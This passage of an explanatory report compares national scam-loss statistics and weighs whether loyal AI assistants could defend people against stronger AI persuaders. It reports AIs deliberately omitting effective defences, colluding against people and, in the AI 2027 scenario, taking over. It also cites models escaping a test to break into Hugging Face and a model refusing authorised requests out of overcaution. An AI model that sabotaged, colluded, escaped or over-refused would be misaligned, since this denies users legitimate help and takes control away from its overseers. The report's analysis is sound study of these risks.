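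The average loss per case of remote card fraud has also fallen, from £300 to £132 in about a decade, even though criminals have tricked people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks now require for many online card payments. In 2025 unauthorised fraud cases rose by 11% but losses fell by 5%, so defences against this kind of fraud kept pace when measured by money lost.

Authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment, is harder to stop. British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. They also receive live signals from mobile networks that help them spot scams in progress. Branch staff can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, which UK Finance credits with saving £58.8 million in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call.

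The name check works best when a criminal diverts a payment meant for somebody else, such as a solicitor or a relative. UK Finance puts these scams in one category, which includes false invoices and people posing as bank staff, police officers or company bosses. Their share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, when they cost £139 million. Losses to fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. In these scams the account belongs to the person the victim means to pay, so the name matches. Investment scams also tend to start with small payments that look normal, and victims who trust the scammer usually go ahead despite a warning.

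Cloned voices and fluent emails should help impersonators most, yet losses to impersonation of banks and the police were the lowest since 2020. Better generators didn't overcome a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. It is unclear from the figures how much the check contributed, because FF News reports that education campaigns also helped to reduce impersonation scams.

BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Authorised fraud cases across the industry rose by only 7%. If attempts rose as much everywhere, the share that succeeded fell by about a third. The average loss per case also rose, by 11%, so total losses went up.

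### Losses since 2020

The FBI collects complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The table shows losses from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) alongside British losses from UK Finance and, for 2026, Business Quarter.

| Year | US losses reported to the FBI | UK authorised fraud | UK unauthorised fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | £421 million | £784 million |
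| 2021 | $6.9 billion | £583 million | £730 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | £485 million | £727 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | £460 million | £709 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | £484 million | £744 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | £576 million | £703 million |
| 2026, first half | – | £316 million | £344 million |

American losses rose fivefold in five years, while total British losses rose by 6%, much less than inflation. Criminals in both countries could use the same AI generators, so these alone can't explain the difference. American losses also grew fastest before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 26% in 2025.

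The recent British figures are worse. Authorised losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, and the number of cases rose by 25%. Losses to investment scams were £126 million, and losses to advance fee scams, in which the victim pays for a promised benefit that never arrives, rose by 73%. Some of the increase comes from older frauds, because UK Finance records a fraud when the case is confirmed, which for investment and romance scams can be years after the fraud began.

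Reported losses in America grew mainly because the average loss per complaint rose. The FBI received 27% more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,699. People reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025, nearly 430% more than in 2020, and an FTC official attributed the increase largely to more people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Daily Hodl (2026). The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice.

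According to the FTC, the number of fraud reports was stable between 2023 and 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive scams would produce this rise, but it could also mean that people who had lost nothing became less likely to report a scam.

### Losses that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began to mark complaints as AI-related. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

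| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Posing as a colleague or supplier by email | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
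| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label applies to any complaint that mentions AI, so it depends on what victims notice and report. Few people can tell whether a language model wrote the email that deceived them, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI may be involved. Barracuda's study found that by April 2025, AI was writing 14% of the emails in which fraudsters posed as colleagues or suppliers. If those emails caused the same average loss as the others, they would account for about $430 million of the losses in the table's second row, not $30 million.

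The label can also overcount AI scams, since a victim may blame AI for a fake that a person made, or may have put money into a fraudulent fund that claimed to trade with AI. The figures also can't show a trend, because the FBI didn't track AI before 2025.

Scams like the one against the woman with the cloned voice account for a very small part of total losses. The FTC warned in November 2026 that scammers can clone a relative's voice (Huffman, 2026, *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*), but the distress calls in the FBI's AI-related complaints cost victims just over $5 million in 2025. Investment scams cost over a hundred times as much, and scammers running them can use AI to write thousands of different conversations at once and fake a celebrity's endorsement. An assistant that detected every cloned voice would therefore prevent much less loss than one that could talk a small share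 of investors out of paying.

### Why countries differ

Scam losses can fall while AI generators improve, as they did in Australia. The country's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in 2023, combines reports from banks, government agencies and the public. By its count, Australians lost A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, a fall of about a third in two years. Over the same period, phone companies blocked scam calls, the financial regulator had thousands of fraudulent websites taken down, and banks added delays and checks to risky payments. These measures began at about the same time, so it's unclear from the totals which of them worked. Losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service were rising again in early 2025.

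In Singapore, scammers turned to other channels after the government made it harder to run scams by text message. After it set up a register of the organisations allowed to send texts under a name, such as a bank's, the government reported a 64% fall in scams by text message between late 2021 and mid-2022. Since January 2023, texts from unregistered names have carried the label "Likely-SCAM". But total scam losses recorded by the police rose from S$661 million in 2022 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, because scammers could still reach people through messaging apps, social media and calls.

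Scam losses in Singapore fell by 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million. A law that took effect on 1 July, after that period, lets the police order banks to restrict the account of anyone the police believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person objects. It is meant for victims who ignore every warning, presumably including those from an AI assistant. A few large cases can also distort a small country's totals. One victim's loss of S$125 million in cryptocurrency made up over a tenth of the 2024 figure.

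Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to close criminals' accounts. Britain was still the only country with such a rule in 2026, according to Seers. The Payment Systems Regulator published an independent evaluation in July that found a £73 million fall in fraud and a net benefit in the first year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

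That finding need not contradict the 19% rise that UK Finance recorded in 2025, because the two cover different payments. The rules apply to domestic transfers by individuals, charities and very small businesses, while UK Finance also counts payments abroad and those by larger companies. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* notes a significant rise in losses through international transfers, so some scammers may have moved to payments outside the rules. Refunds also give victims a reason to report small losses they might not have reported before, which would raise the number of recorded cases without any increase in fraud.

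Reimbursement also changes who bears the loss. Firms returned £205.7 million to victims of authorised fraud in the first half of 2026, or 65% of what criminals took. That left victims about £110 million worse off, compared with about £98 million a year earlier. The total stolen rose by 22%, while victims' losses after refunds rose by about 13%. UK Finance objects that refunds don't stop the fraud, because the criminals keep the money. That is correct, though UK Finance has an interest in the argument, because its members pay the refunds and want technology and phone companies to share the cost.

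The US FBI finds and contacts people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments, often before they know they are victims. It estimates that this operation has saved more than $500 million since 2024. That is less than 4% of what such scams would take in two years at the 2025 rate of $7.2 billion a year, but it suggests that an outsider with evidence can persuade victims to stop paying, even in frauds that unfold slowly. An AI assistant would have to do this without a federal agent's authority.

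### Under-reporting and revisions

Most victims never report their losses. The FTC estimated that fraud cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, almost 16 times the amount reported to the agency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion. That is also about seven times the FBI's figure for AI, so it appears to be the FBI's number scaled up, and adds no evidence about how much fraud uses AI.

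Constant under-reporting would make the totals too low but would not distort the trend. A change in the share of victims who report would distort it. If one American victim in 16 reported a loss last year and one in 12 did this year, reported losses would rise by a third even if fraud had not changed.

Published figures also change later. Which? reported that British losses had stayed at £1.17 billion for a second year, but UK Finance's 2026 report puts the second of those years, 2024, at £1.23 billion, a 5% rise. For the first half of 2025, UK Finance (2025) originally reported losses of £629.3 million. A year later it announced an 8% increase, which implies a revised figure of about £611 million for that half. Against the original figure, the increase would have been under 5%.

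Comparisons of losses between countries are even less reliable. Singapore's police recorded losses of about S$180 per resident in 2024, while authorised fraud in Britain came to about £7 per resident. Singaporeans may be richer targets, but much of the gap must come from what each body counts. British banks report payments from their customers' accounts, so a victim who sends a scammer cryptocurrency she already owned may not appear in the British figures.

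### What assistants have added

The official figures provide almost no evidence about AI assistants, because the assistants are too new. The British data end in June 2026, before ChatGPT and Claude gained their scam detector and before personal agents reached a mass market. Phone warnings are older but work only on some phones, in some countries, and often only for people who turn them on.

Even if an assistant were very effective, its effect would be hard to see in national loss totals. If all 5.2 million daily users of Meta's Muse were American adults, they would be about 2% of American adults. If Muse halved their losses, national losses would fall by about 1%, whereas the FBI's total rose by 26% in 2025. Comparing Muse users with everybody else could also mislead, as the comparison of computers with and without antivirus did, because the two groups may behave differently.

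A phone maker or bank could measure the effect of scam warnings by turning them on for a random half of its customers a year before the rest. If 1% of people without warnings lose money to a scam in a year, the trial would need about 40,000 people in each half to reliably detect a one-fifth reduction in that rate. Large companies have many times that number of customers. Measuring the money saved would take a much larger trial, because a few losses of $100,000 or more can outweigh thousands of small ones.

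## Arguments about assistants facing much stronger persuaders

The AI persuaders that researchers have tested beat champion debaters by a few points, and much of that lead came from writing faster and at greater length. Later systems may be superintelligent, meaning far better than any person at almost everything, including persuasion. No experiment can show how people would fare against such a system, so the debate rests on arguments and imagined scenarios. Most of it concerns AI systems that try to take power rather than fraudsters seeking £1,800, but in either case the woman with the voice message would face a persuader much stronger than she is.

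### Buterin's proposal

The idea that she should have a powerful AI of her own comes from a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its pessimistic ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligent systems whose aims differ from those of their makers. The company and the government trust the systems, which kill almost everyone in 2030.

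Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that defenders with similar technology could make biological attacks and hacking unreliable. Persuasion could keep people from building those defences by convincing them that there is no threat.

He hopes people will get their information from many sources instead of a few. He also wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and checks what they see online. A superhuman persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He thinks scam protection is a natural market for testing the idea.

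Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very hard. His more modest goal is to protect people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. Many of those he knows already consult several AIs before making a decision. Protecting only this group would do little against fraud, whose victims are spread across the whole population.

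The proposal works only if the analyser is nearly as capable as the persuader, is on the user's side, and exists by the time the persuader does, and if people use it. Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they become more convincing the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

### How close the analyser has to be

Kokotajlo thinks defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose, because the stronger system could find a strategy they hadn't thought of or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take more than three months. If he is right, a company that takes the time to do this work falls too far behind for its AI to help.

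Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, defended Buterin in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He thinks a six-month lag is acceptable because an AI takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He concludes that a world in which only one company has trustworthy AI is much safer than it seems, which is a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one. This argument is weaker for persuasion, since a persuader doesn't need factories and could win over an official or empty a bank account within days.

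The gap is also wider than a comparison of products suggests, because companies have models they haven't released. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public couldn't have used an analyser built on that unreleased model. This matters less for ordinary fraud, because scammers mostly have to use the same public models as everyone else.

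Running the analyser on the user's own device, as Buterin wants, makes near-parity even harder. The leading commercial models run only on computers that their makers control, so the analyser would have to be an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. In the phishing test by Tan and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 often failed on emails that Claude Sonnet 5 caught every time. Newer open-weight models would presumably do better, but the largest don't fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so a local analyser would be further behind the leading models than the best open-weight model is. The user could rent a powerful computer instead, but would then have to trust its owner.

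Even with an equally capable model, the defender may find the job harder to train for. Beth Barnes argued this in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* lists among its readings on the subject:

1. Developers improve a model by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly.
2. To reward persuasion, they only have to ask listeners whether they are convinced. Anyone can answer, on any subject.
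3. To reward correct explanation, they need experts to check whether it really is correct.
4. The same budget therefore buys much more training in persuasion.

If a listener's rating costs $1 and an expert's check costs $100, for example, then $100,000 buys 100,000 ratings or 1,000 checks. A company can also train a persuader by accident, because customers tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Scammers get feedback sooner than defenders do, since they know at once whether the victim has paid.

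Barnes still thought people could resist, because she expected evolution to have made them hard to manipulate in short conversations with someone they don't trust. She rated the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the threat from AI systems that seek power. She worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. If an assistant is reliable on everything its users can check, they will also believe it on what they can't check, so it would be a better persuader than any stranger.

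Finnveden's *Project ideas* offers a partial answer to the training problem. Developers can test a model on questions whose answers they know and the model doesn't, such as how events turned out after its training data ends. They can then apply the methods that find the truth to questions nobody can check. Fraud suits this approach better than philosophy or politics, because many scams eventually come to light. Developers could train an assistant on last year's conversations once the outcomes are known, though the scams it learned from would be a year old.

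### Whose side the analyser is on

Kokotajlo points out that in the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain believes it has. A smaller company might work this out in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's systems could be hindering it with regulation and distractions. American officials couldn't turn to the AI of OpenBrain's Chinese rival either, because it isn't reliably loyal to anyone, and they would have good reason to distrust an analyser made in China.

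In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), raised the broader objection that AI would produce all the new defensive tools, and in the scenario the best AIs are allied with one another. If a tool would stop them, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. Demski doubts that hundreds of AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their models in similar ways on similar data.

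Davidson thinks people could catch an AI that held back on defence work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI against it. He admits that a company probably wouldn't do this. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could run plenty of impressive defence projects and omit only the ones that would work, and that people would never agree that the omissions proved anything.

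Davidson also asks why the AIs would all side with one another when one could inform on the rest in return for a deal with people. Finnveden answers that people are unlikely to offer enough, and that beyond some level of ability they couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth. The second problem is also serious for Buterin's proposal. If the persuader and the analyser contradict each other, the user still has to decide between them, and the judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment often chose wrongly.

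We can only guess whether future AIs will be loyal, but we can check what companies promise their customers today. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 for the Loyal Agents project and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability left users with the risk of relying on the product, and paying for a better subscription generally didn't change this.

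Greenwood thinks this is a commercial choice. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal protection for what they tell their lawyers. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model could likewise accept duties that the model's maker doesn't.

Greenwood also tested whether a model would keep to such a contract, using GPT-4o-mini and 47 invented situations. An AI judge approved 33 of the 40 responses in consumer situations and all seven in business ones. In some failures, the model was too cautious and refused requests the user had authorised. A commercial conflict of interest could have swayed the model in only three situations, and the model passed all three. That is too few to show much, since a model that failed half the time would pass three in a row one time in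 eight.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, rather than on the agents themselves, because software has no money to pay damages and no legal standing. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests, and use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough because users can't see the options an agent rejected.

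A missing warning is even harder to notice. Once Meta charges for sales made through Muse, a customer who lost money to a questionable seller wouldn't know whether an assistant without that incentive would have warned her. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues expect lawsuits by individuals to be too weak a remedy, and want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Their proposal covers only agents that act with authority the user has delegated, so it might not cover an assistant that reads messages and gives warnings.

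Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would turn some of this into American law. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The June draft, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would bar an agent from benefiting itself at its user's expense, causing her reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against her directions or reasonable expectations. No contract or consent could waive these duties. If a fraud victim told her agent to pay, the ban on foreseeable harm would seem to require it to refuse once it had good evidence of the fraud.

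The draft would also let users appoint an agent to manage their interactions on any platform with more than 50 million American customers. An assistant from another company could then read a user's messages on social media, where much fraud begins and the phone's own warnings may not reach. But the draft counts a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platform's interface. That would burden the locally run assistants that Buterin favours. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft doesn't settle who bears the loss when an attacker manipulates an agent through prompt injection.

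Such a law could make companies more loyal, but it couldn't make an AI system loyal if its maker didn't know how.

### Whether the defence would arrive in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the same discussion that defences seldom come before the threats they address. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, meaning delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot, and why nobody had built it beforehand. ChatGPT's scam detector fits this pattern, since it was added more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

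The example is better evidence of companies' priorities than of the technology's limits. By 2024, Costello and colleagues had shown that a chatbot could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Delusions are a different and harder problem, but the experiment suggests that a developer could at least have made a start on it. Yudkowsky's objection still stands, because a tool can't protect people if nobody builds it.

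Late defenses also matter more in some cases than in others. Spam filters came after spam and still kept it tolerable, because each message did limited harm and defenders could learn from it. If an AI persuaded a government to give it control, defenders might have no chance to learn from the failure and try again. The argument from past delays is therefore stronger for AI takeover than for fraud, although the first victims of a new scam still lose their money.

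Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who built the analysers, because nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's systems might already be working against anyone who tried. But Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI will increasingly do the development work itself, so anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong tools quickly. The main obstacles would then be money and getting people to trust the right tools. However, attackers could also pay for faster development, and Forethought expects access to the best AI to be unequal.

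### A filter that never lets its user change her mind

If adopted, these assistants might protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Finnveden warns that some people will ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and so lose any chance of changing their minds. Communities could also press their members to use such filters. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* raises the worry that AI could help people defend mistaken beliefs indefinitely.

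A fraud victim could use her assistant in this way without meaning to. Suppose an investment fraudster tells her that banks lie to stop customers from moving their money, and she asks her assistant to hide the bank's messages. An assistant that complied would be protecting the fraud. One that refused would be deciding for her which persuaders she should hear, and she might switch to an assistant that complied.

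Finnveden describes a method, which he takes from Davidson, that could avoid much of this problem. Developers would train an AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. The assistant could point these out without taking a side on the conclusion. The reasoning is the same as for a detector's warnings. In this invented example, a stranger recommends an investment:

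| What the woman learns | Share of honest offers where she would learn it | Share of frauds where she would learn it | Effect on the odds that the offer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account page shows steady profits | 80% | 80% | None |
| The stranger says he got rich this way | 20% | 80% | Divided by 4 |
| The regulator confirms the firm and the account number | 90% | 3% | Multiplied by 30 |

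The profits may impress her most, but they are worthless as evidence because a fraudster can invent them as easily as an honest firm can report them. The assistant would apply the same test to the bank's arguments, so it wouldn't commit her to either view. A much stronger persuader could still mislead her by presenting only the true facts that help its case, and the shares in the table would be hard to estimate for a new kind of fraud.

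### Shared tools instead of personal ones

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that serve many people at once. In one, AI would write notes for pages anywhere on the internet, like the notes that users of the social network X can add to misleading posts. The system would show only notes that a large and varied majority of readers were likely to find helpful. Other tools would flag misleading rhetoric, track how often public figures' past claims proved true, and trace a claim back to its sources.

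One argument for sharing checks among readers is that it lowers the cost for each of them. Forethought estimates that checking one short post with a good model costs between 1 and 10 cents, which is too much for each reader to pay but trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Marking up everything a person reads in an hour would take about 3 million tokens (word fragments) and cost at least $1, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with the best models. If 10,000 people read the same pages, a $100 bill comes to one cent each.

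Forethought expects shared notes to help mostly by changing what people publish, because lying would become more likely to damage the liar's reputation. That would restrain politicians and companies, but a scammer can abandon a name as soon as it attracts warnings. The notes also can't appear in private conversations, where slow investment frauds take place, though they could expose a fake celebrity endorsement or a fraudulent website before the conversation starts.

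Neither kind of tool is likely to spread without help, since most people won't look for one. Forethought suggests that a personal "epistemic guardian angel" might be sold like antivirus software, or that browsers and social networks could build the tools in. Once a tool is popular, people may keep trusting it whether or not it is trustworthy. A mediocre early product could recommend itself and disparage its rivals, and an attacker who corrupted a shared tool could mislead all its users at once. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work.

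One of its proposals would also help people choose a personal assistant. In a "flip test", the tester asks an AI two versions of a question that differ only in which company stands to gain, and looks for a bias towards the AI's maker. To test a defensive assistant, the tester could send it the same doubtful offer from one of its maker's paying partners and from an unconnected seller, and see whether it warns the user about both.
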